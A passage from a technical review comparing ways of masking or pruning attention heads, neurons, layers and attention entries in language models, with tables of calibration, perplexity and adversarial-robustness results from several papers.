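The program needs at most ten questions per group, or 40 per dataset, and takes about a minute. To decide how many heads to mask, Ren and colleagues tried every number from 1 to 20 and chose the one that gave the best calibration while lowering accuracy by no more than 1%. This gave 10 heads for Llama-3.1-8B and 8 each for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

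They compare the mask with temperature scaling, a standard method that divides all of a model's logits by one number. This changes the model's confidence but never its answers, so accuracy stays the same as the unmasked model's. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, the error is 10 points. MedMCQA is a medical exam.

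| Model and exam | Accuracy: unmasked / masked | Calibration error: temperature scaling / masked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MMLU | 66.5% / 67.3% | 6.6 / 6.0 |
| Llama, MMLU | 60.1% / 61.2% | 5.7 / 4.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 59.9% / 61.0% | 9.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemma, MedMCQA | 56.1% / 58.7% | 5.6 / 3.8 |
| Llama, MedMCQA | 57.5% / 57.7% | 5.6 / 3.7 |
| Mistral, MedMCQA | 48.7% / 48.5% | 6.0 / 3.8 |

The mask improves calibration in every row, but on MMLU the gains are under one point. The accuracy gains are uncertain too. Llama's accuracy on MMLU with the mask had a standard deviation of 6.3 points across runs, far more than its 1.1-point gain.

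The method targets confident errors, but it reduced miscalibration more on correct answers given with low confidence. The improvement on confident errors is also hard to interpret. If both groups were chosen using the unmasked model's answers, they contain the cases where its confidence was unusually far off, and almost any change to the model would tend to bring confidence back towards the average.

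A random mask would show how much of the improvement arises in this way, but the one Ren and colleagues tested probably isn't a fair control. They describe it as matched in size but don't say to which mask. It lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy to 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and masking ten random heads is unlikely to have such a large effect. When Liu and Chu masked 2% to 4% of heads at random (about 20 to 40 heads in the same Llama model), accuracy fell by 4.1 points on average across their six models. The random mask in the CoCHI experiment is probably as large as the full list of suspect heads, since masking that whole list also lowered accuracy to about guessing level (22%). A fairer control would rank the heads at random and then use the same search to find the best number to mask.

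Another of their tests casts doubt on the idea that particular heads cause confident errors. Masking only the heads that support the confident wrong answers lowered accuracy to 20%, so the model evidently needs many of those heads for right answers too. This makes sense, because a model has to read the question and the four options whether its answer is right or wrong. Li and colleagues similarly found early heads that contribute to both correct and incorrect predictions.

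### Damage to other abilities

CoCHI's tests cover only multiple-choice questions, and SPRINT's only mathematics, so neither shows how its masks affect other kinds of output. Masking can do serious damage to other outputs without affecting the test used to choose the heads. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), masking redundant heads in three models cut the reproduction of memorised text by 44% to 94%, while performance on the language-modelling benchmark used to choose the heads held steady or improved. Different ways of choosing the heads gave different masks with the same effect.

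Losing memorised text is welcome if the text is private or copyrighted, but the model may also become worse at quoting a law or a poem word for word, which a multiple-choice exam wouldn't reveal. A per-input mask limits this risk if it is rarely applied. TCR, for example, leaves the model unchanged at every token where its entropy is below the threshold, whereas a fixed mask affects every token of every answer.

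## Whole heads compared with smaller and larger units

A whole head can be too large or too small a unit to remove. A head that picks up distracting text may also support the right answer, so masking it removes the useful contribution along with the distraction. An engineer who only wants a smaller and faster model may do better by removing the attention from a few whole layers than by picking heads one at a time. In recent tests on language models, removing attention from the upper layers did much less damage than removing the same number of heads spread over more layers. The few comparisons of how unit size affects resistance to attack vary too many other factors to show which size works best.

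### What each unit saves and affects

The table uses Llama-3.1-8B, in which every layer has 32 query heads in 8 groups. The parameter counts follow from the sizes of the model's matrices.

| Unit | Parameters | What removing it saves | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weight | 1 | Usually nothing | One connection, for every token |
| Attention entry | 0 | Nothing, unless the kernel skips it | How much one token takes from one other token |
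| Feed-forward neuron | 12,288 | Memory and arithmetic | One number per token |
| Query head | 1.05 million | Memory and arithmetic, but no cache | One way of attending |
| Key-value group | 5.24 million | Memory, arithmetic and an eighth of the layer's cache | Four query heads at once |
| Attention layer | 41.9 million | Memory, arithmetic and the layer's whole cache | All 32 query heads at once |

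Removing single weights leaves a matrix of the same size with scattered zeros, which ordinary programs still multiply by. *NIRVANA* (Ai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that this unstructured pruning loses almost no accuracy but brings no practical speed-up. A compromise is to zero two of every four neighbouring weights, a regular pattern that lets recent Nvidia chips skip the zeros. However, fine-tuning changes the zeros to other numbers, which destroys the pattern. Removing whole neurons or heads leaves smaller matrices without gaps, which run faster on ordinary chips. Some matrix sizes still suit the hardware better than others, so *NIRVANA* rounds every remaining dimension to a multiple of 8.

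A smaller unit isn't always a more precise one. Changing one weight in a query matrix slightly alters that head's attention for every token of every text, while blocking one attention entry, which is computed from thousands of weights, affects only one pair of tokens in one text. But the harmful entries differ from text to text and can't be listed in advance, so the program needs a rule for choosing which entries to block, such as those from the last token to a retrieved document.

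### Heads against neurons

A pruning method that chooses between heads and neurons has to compare units of very different sizes. NIRVANA ranks both together. To score a unit, it multiplies each weight by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight, takes the absolute value, and adds up the results. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 adds 0.1 to its unit's score.

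A key-value group in Llama-3.1-8B contains 427 times as many weights as a neuron, so the sum over its weights will usually be larger even if each weight matters less. Pruning by this sum alone would therefore tend to remove neurons and keep nearly all the heads. Ai and colleagues correct for this with a ratio that sets how heavily the method prunes attention relative to the feed-forward layers.

Another approach fixes the split in advance. Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme (2026), in *Prune, Update and Trim*, adopt a rule from an earlier method called 2SSP. To remove a share $s$ of the parameters from a model with $L$ layers, the rule removes the attention of

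$$N = \text{round}\left(L\,s^{\,F/(1.5A)}\right)$$

layers, where $F$ is the number of feed-forward parameters and $A$ the number of attention parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, $F$ is 4.2 times $A$. Removing half of the parameters gives 32 × 0.5^2.8 ≈ 4.6, which rounds to 5 layers. Attention then loses 16% of its parameters, while the feed-forward layers have to lose about 58% of theirs.

By this rule, removing neurons is the better way to save memory. However, attention takes a larger share of the running time on long texts, so an engineer who wants to process long documents faster has a reason to remove attention even where removing neurons would do less harm per parameter.

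### Key-value groups against whole attention layers

2SSP removes the attention of whole layers. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues argue that only some of a layer's heads may be essential, so their method, Putri, removes the same amount of attention in single key-value groups. It measures the model's perplexity without each group in turn and removes the groups whose absence leaves perplexity lowest, eight at a time in a model with eight groups per layer. In the Llama example, Putri can remove 40 groups from anywhere in the model instead of all the attention in five layers.

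NIRVANA already handled grouped-query attention in 2025 by scoring query heads together with the keys and values they share, although existing head-pruning methods have been described as unsuitable for it.

The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text after each method removed half of the parameters. Lower is better.

| Model | Intact | 2SSP (whole attention layers) | Putri (key-value groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
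| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 34.8 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.7 | 41.9 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.6 | 23.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6 | 19.4 | 15.2 |

Putri did better on the Qwen models and worse on Llama. But Putri also recalculates the remaining feed-forward weights to compensate for the missing neurons, and prunes the feed-forward layers in order so that each is adjusted for the pruning before it. When Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues removed these changes one at a time on two Qwen models, omitting the recalculation hurt results most. Going back to pruning whole attention layers usually hurt results too, but some of the reduced versions matched or beat the full method in particular cases.

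This is weak evidence for preferring groups to layers. The choice was also unlikely to matter much, because attention made up only about 6% of the parameters that either method removed from Llama.

Neither method left a very useful model at this level. Qwen3-14B averaged 72.3% on six multiple-choice tests before pruning, 45.1% after pruning with Putri and 43.0% after pruning with 2SSP, while guessing would give about 33%. On MMLU, both pruned models fell to the level of guessing. Removing a quarter of the parameters from Qwen3-4B raised its perplexity from 13.8 to only 15.8 with Putri and to 20.5 with 2SSP.

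### Removing only queries and keys

Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, remove only the query and key matrices, and only in a model's top layers. Without queries and keys a head can't compare tokens, so each token simply passes its own value through the output matrix. Leaving out normalisation, a pruned layer computes

$$y = x + \alpha\,x\,W_V W_O$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the value and output matrices and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The method, called HARP, needs $\alpha$ because averaging over tokens usually changes the size of the result. The head in the first section gave its three tokens the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their values were 2, 4 and 10, so its output was 4.2. If the third token is the current one, HARP outputs 10 instead, more than twice as much. An $\alpha$ of 0.4 would bring that down to 4.

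The argument for choosing the top layers is that token vectors tend to become more alike there. If all the vectors point in nearly the same direction, every key matches a query about equally well, and the head spreads its attention almost evenly over similar values. Its output then differs little from a single token's value.

To set $\alpha$, the program starts at the top layer, tries values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, keeps the one that gives the lowest perplexity, and moves down a layer. This took under two hours for eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B on one H100 chip.

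Liu and Liu compared HARP with methods that remove whole heads from a range of layers. They tuned that range separately for each competing method, which makes the comparison fairer. In the table, every method disables a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's heads. In the last row, HARP also removes some neurons, so that it removes the same share of parameters as the competing methods.

| Method | Parameters removed | GSM8K | Five tasks with written answers | Six multiple-choice tasks |
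|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 49.7% | 43.1% | 65.6% |
| Whole heads, by weight size | 4.8% | 2.6% | 18.3% | 62.1% |
| Whole heads, by gradient (LLM-Pruner) | 4.8% | 2.6% | 20.6% | 58.7% |
| HARP | 3.3% | 36.2% | 31.1% | 64.0% |
| HARP and neurons | 4.8% | 31.8% | 29.1% | 63.4% |

With the same number of parameters removed, combining HARP with neuron pruning let the model solve about twelve times as many GSM8K word problems as either method that removed whole heads. The multiple-choice scores show little of this difference.

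In a more extreme case, Gemma2-9B scored 69.5% on the multiple-choice tasks after one method removed a seventh of its heads, slightly above the intact model's 69.1%, but it solved no GSM8K problems. With HARP, it scored 69.0% on the multiple-choice tasks and solved 30% of the GSM8K problems. Liu and Liu suggest that multiple-choice tasks suffer less from pruning because the model only has to pick one of a few options, while a written answer requires predicting each token from the whole vocabulary.

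HARP isn't always better. On a code-completion test, HARP lowered Mistral-7B's score from 64.9 to 40.2, while removing whole heads by weight size lowered it only to 49.7. Llama fell from 68.7 to 14.5 with HARP. Completing code often requires repeating an exact name from much earlier in the file, and the top layers may contribute more to this than the theory predicts.

The position of the layers matters a great deal. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1, removing the queries and keys from the top eight layers left Llama with an average of 60.4% on the multiple-choice tasks. Removing them from the bottom eight left it with 32.7%, which is below chance.

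Whether keeping the values helps is less clear. From the top layer down, the search on Llama-3.1-8B set $\alpha$ to 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0 and 0. Where $\alpha$ is 0, the layer's attention contributes nothing, so an engineer can also delete its value and output matrices. The 3.3% in the table matches the parameter count if Liu and Liu deleted these matrices. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, $\alpha$ was 0 in six of the eight layers.

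In practice, HARP comes close to removing whole attention layers. With $\alpha$ at 1 in every pruned layer, the average on written answers was 3.4%, compared with 31.1% using the values found by search. But that comparison doesn't show how much better the searched values are than setting $\alpha$ to 0 in all eight layers, which would be simpler and save more memory.

Pruning Llama in this way cut the time to process a text by 4% at 1,024 tokens and by 16.7% at 65,536. It should also shrink the key-value cache by a quarter, since 8 of the 32 layers no longer attend to earlier tokens and so need no cache. Deleting a quarter of the query heads individually might not shrink the cache at all.

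### Single weights against heads and neurons under attack

The EarlyRobust experiments on BERT provide the closest comparison of resistance to attack across unit sizes. EarlyRobust uses attacked inputs to choose which heads and neurons to remove. Xi and colleagues compared it with RobusT, which also searches with attacked inputs but learns a binary mask over individual weights. The table gives RobusT's result first and EarlyRobust's second.

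| Measure | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters left (millions) | 68 / 58 | 60 / 63 | 60 / 69 |
| Clean accuracy | 91.8% / 91.8% | 90.9% / 92.8% | 94.9% / 94.4% |
| Under TextFooler | 58.6% / 63.8% | 28.6% / 28.8% | 35.2% / 41.0% |
| Under TextBugger | 63.6% / 63.8% | 43.1% / 46.3% | 49.0% / 50.0% |
| Under BERT-Attack | 58.0% / 63.0% | 20.8% / 22.7% | 21.8% / 32.2% |

EarlyRobust led in all nine tests under attack, but several margins are tiny. Its 0.2-point lead on SST-2 under TextFooler equals about two of the 872 sentences. Its 5.2-point lead on IMDB equals 26 of 500 reviews, which could still be partly luck. Only its 10-point lead on AG News under BERT-Attack is hard to attribute to chance.

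EarlyRobust also kept more parameters than RobusT on SST-2 and AG News and fewer on IMDB. Since robustness falls sharply once pruning goes too far, part of the difference in robustness on the first two datasets could come from RobusT's heavier pruning. Still, the results suggest that removing heads and neurons need not make a model less robust than removing single weights does. This is mildly surprising, because a method that can choose single weights has far more options.

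EarlyRobust's advantage in speed is much clearer. It trains far faster than ordinary adversarial training, while RobusT took more than twice as long on IMDB. Much of this advantage comes from stopping the search early rather than from the size of the units. The smaller matrices also contribute, and they keep saving time after training, which scattered zeros would not.

### Taking the same share from every layer

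EarlyRobust ranks heads across the whole model, and does the same for neurons, so some layers lose many heads or neurons and others few. Xi and colleagues also tested ranking them within each layer and removing the same share from every layer. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler.

| How the program ranked the parts | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and neurons across the model | 63.8% | 28.8% | 41.0% |
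| Heads within each layer, neurons across the model | 56.0% | 24.3% | 39.6% |
| Neurons within each layer, heads across the model | 35.4% | 12.0% | 38.4% |
| Heads and neurons within each layer | 1.2% | 11.7% | 36.8% |

Clean accuracy on IMDB stayed between 91.4% and 91.7% in all four versions, so it again hid the difference.

Per weight removed, heads are at least about as sensitive as neurons to the way the program ranks them, although Xi and colleagues conclude that neurons are more sensitive. The program removed most of the weights from neurons, 22.6 million on IMDB against 4.7 million from heads. On that dataset, ranking neurons within layers lowered the score by 28.4 points, or 1.3 points per million weights removed, while ranking heads within layers lowered it by 7.8 points, or 1.7 per million. The drop on SST-2 was about 1 point per million for both, and on AG News it was 0.2 for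 neurons and 0.3 for heads.

The two changes also interact differently on each dataset. On IMDB, making both reduced the score by 62.6 points, far more than the 36.2-point sum of the separate losses. This may be because EarlyRobust tends to remove heads from some layers and neurons from others, whereas removing equal shares forces every layer to lose both. The combined loss was smaller than the sum on SST-2 and about equal to it on AG News, so the collapse to 1.2% on IMDB shouldn't be taken as typical of pruning.

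### Defences that leave every head in place

Several defences change how attention works without removing any heads. Their tests use different models and attacks from those in the EarlyRobust experiments, so the results are not enough to tell whether these defences work better or worse than pruning.

The coarsest of them acts on a layer's whole attention block, and only on its gradient. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, weaken the attacks that an image classifier faces early in adversarial training. To build an attack, the program needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, and at every layer this gradient passes both through the attention and through the residual connection around it. If $\mathcal{A}(z)$ is the attention output for input $z$, the two routes together multiply the gradient by

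$$u\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{A}}{\partial z} + 1$$

where $u$ is normally 1. The method sets $u$ to 0 at random, which blocks the route through attention. If the slope of the attention is 2, for example, the factor drops from 3 to 1. The classifier itself still runs with all its heads. The attack becomes weaker because it follows an incomplete gradient. The chance of blocking starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 over the first 5 to 20 passes through the data, after which the classifier faces attacks at full strength.

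Mo and colleagues tested ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, using a strong combination of attacks called AutoAttack. Accuracy under attack rose in eight models and fell in two. ViT-B gained 0.6 points and Swin-S gained 1.2, while Swin-B lost 2.5. Mo and colleagues chose the best warm-up length separately for each model, so gains of this size may be slightly overstated.

ConViT-B gained 15 points, from 34.2% to 49.2%, but its clean accuracy also rose, from 61.5% to 85.4%. Ordinary adversarial training had evidently gone badly for that model, and a gentler start fixed the problem. The result supports using the method as a training aid but provides little evidence that attention is a weak point.

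A second defence blocks attention to particular tokens. Attacked texts often draw attention to irrelevant words, so *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* reduces the attention that the most popular tokens receive. In each layer, the program works as follows:

1. It adds up the attention that each token receives from all other tokens in all heads.
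2. It picks the tokens with the highest totals. Their number is random, between 10% and 20% of the length of the text, and changes with every layer and every run.
3. It sets all attention to these tokens to 0, or for some models only reduces it. It doesn't rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1.

The number is random because an attacker could otherwise learn to exploit the next most popular tokens. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against a fine-tuned BERT on product reviews. PWWS, like TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. One comparison model keeps ordinary dropout on during use.

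| Attack | Direct: ordinary / dynamic / dropout | Reused texts: dynamic / dropout |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 38.1% / 41.9% / 35.8% | 38.4% / 56.0% |
| TextFooler | 47.5% / 52.9% / 45.2% | 33.5% / 46.6% |
| PWWS | 61.3% / 55.3% / 45.1% | 33.0% / 59.4% |

In direct attacks, where the attacker can query the defended model, dynamic attention made BERT easier to fool with two of the three attack methods, though TextFooler needed 651 queries per text instead of 379. Simple dropout did better against all three. Dynamic attention did lower the success of direct attacks with two lighter forms of tuning, which train only a small set of added vectors.

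Dynamic attention looks much stronger in the last column, which tests texts that had already fooled the ordinary model. Only 33% to 38% of them also fool the model with dynamic attention. Most of this fall from 100%, between 63% and 88% depending on the attack, could come from almost any change to the model. When the researchers trained two ordinary models on the same reviews, only 41% to 58% of the texts that fooled one also fooled the other. Dynamic attention's advantage here is the rest of the fall and its lead over dropout.

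The defence that works on the smallest units masks single attention entries. *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention* (Liong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) first shows how much depends on a few of these entries. Its attack does not change the text. It masks the 1% of entries in a head that have the largest gradients, then moves on to other heads until the answer changes. This overturned at least 98.9% of BERT's correct answers on three multiple-choice tasks that require reading or reasoning, but only 27.4% on SST-2 film reviews, where a single word often determines the answer. Masking entries at random overturned 78% on one of the three tasks, so part of the attack's success comes from making many attempts on answers that were uncertain to begin with.

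Liong and colleagues' defence, S-Attend, blocks random entries in all heads during fine-tuning. It resembles ordinary attention dropout, and they contrast it with methods that mask whole heads. On ReClor, a test of logical reasoning with four options per question, ordinary BERT scored 51.8% on clean texts and 0.8% on texts altered by TextFooler. With half of the entries blocked during fine-tuning, BERT scored 52.8% on clean texts and 51.4% on altered ones. Adversarial training with FreeLB gave 50.4% and 50.2% respectively.

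A defence that loses almost no accuracy under attack is suspicious. Liong and colleagues describe scoring the models on test sets that the attack programs had altered, which suggests that every model faced the same texts. If those texts were altered to fool the ordinary BERT, any retrained model would do much better on them. Even with the defence, the attack on attention entries overturned every correct answer on ReClor when it could block 1% of a head's entries. When it could block only 0.1%, it overturned 87%, compared with 99.6% for the ordinary model. Liong and colleagues acknowledge that attention remains vulnerable.

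### Blocking part of a head's attention

Attention entries are the most useful unit when one head has both helpful and harmful effects. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied how an irrelevant sentence before a question affects the answer. Putting "Computers are useful." before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, although the sentence suggests no other capital. A sentence that states the answer raises that logit by 4.8.

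Kukreja and colleagues searched for heads that attend to the irrelevant sentence and contribute less to the right answer when that sentence is present. For each prompt, they scored a head by multiplying its attention to the sentence by the drop in its contribution. For example, a head that gives half its attention to the sentence and contributes 2 less to "Berlin" scores 1. They call the heads with the highest average scores intrusion heads.

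The output of such a head has two parts, $P$ from the irrelevant sentence and $U$ from everything else. $P$ makes words like "Computers" more likely but hardly affects "Berlin". "Berlin" loses support because the irrelevant sentence takes attention away from the question, so the head passes on less information from it and $U$ shrinks.

Masking the whole head would remove $P$ and $U$ together, including the support for "Berlin" that is left. The alternative is to block only the head's attention from the last token to the irrelevant sentence. The softmax then shares the freed attention among the other tokens. If the sentence was getting a share $a$ of the attention, the head's output changes by

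$$-P + \frac{a}{1-a}\,U$$

assuming that the head's own inputs stay the same. Suppose a head would add 4 to the score of "Berlin" without the irrelevant sentence. The sentence takes half of the attention, so the head now adds 2 to "Berlin" and 1 to "Computers".

| Intervention | Added to "Berlin" | Added to "Computers" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Mask the whole head | 0 | 0 |
| Block attention to the sentence | 4 | 0 |

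Kukreja and colleagues use this split of a head's output to argue against masking the whole head. Their accuracy results are for blocking. They used simple factual questions to pick about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, and left out heads that also retrieve useful evidence from the context. They then used the same heads for four other tasks in four models of about 7 billion parameters.

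Blocking recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to the distracting text, with a range of 48.5% to 63.3% across tasks. For example, if distraction lowers a model's accuracy from 60% to 40%, recovering 57% of the loss brings it back to about 51%.

The choice of heads matters as much as the choice of entries. Average recovery fell to 30.5% with the top 20 heads, some of which also retrieve evidence. In a separate test on factual questions and simple sentences about people, blocking the same kind of attention in all heads of the middle layers raised the correct answer's logit by at most 0.17.

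These heads also differ from the entrainment heads, which make a model repeat words from its context. None of the 20 heads with the highest intrusion scores belonged to the entrainment set. The entrainment experiments did not settle whether masking would make a model worse at using a document that contains the answer. Kukreja and colleagues tested prompts with helpful context and found that blocking kept most of the benefit.

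That result determines how useful the method is. The program can't identify which passages are relevant, so someone has to specify which tokens to block. A user who already knew which passages were distracting could delete them from the prompt, so blocking is worthwhile only if a user can apply it to all the retrieved text and still benefit from the useful passages.
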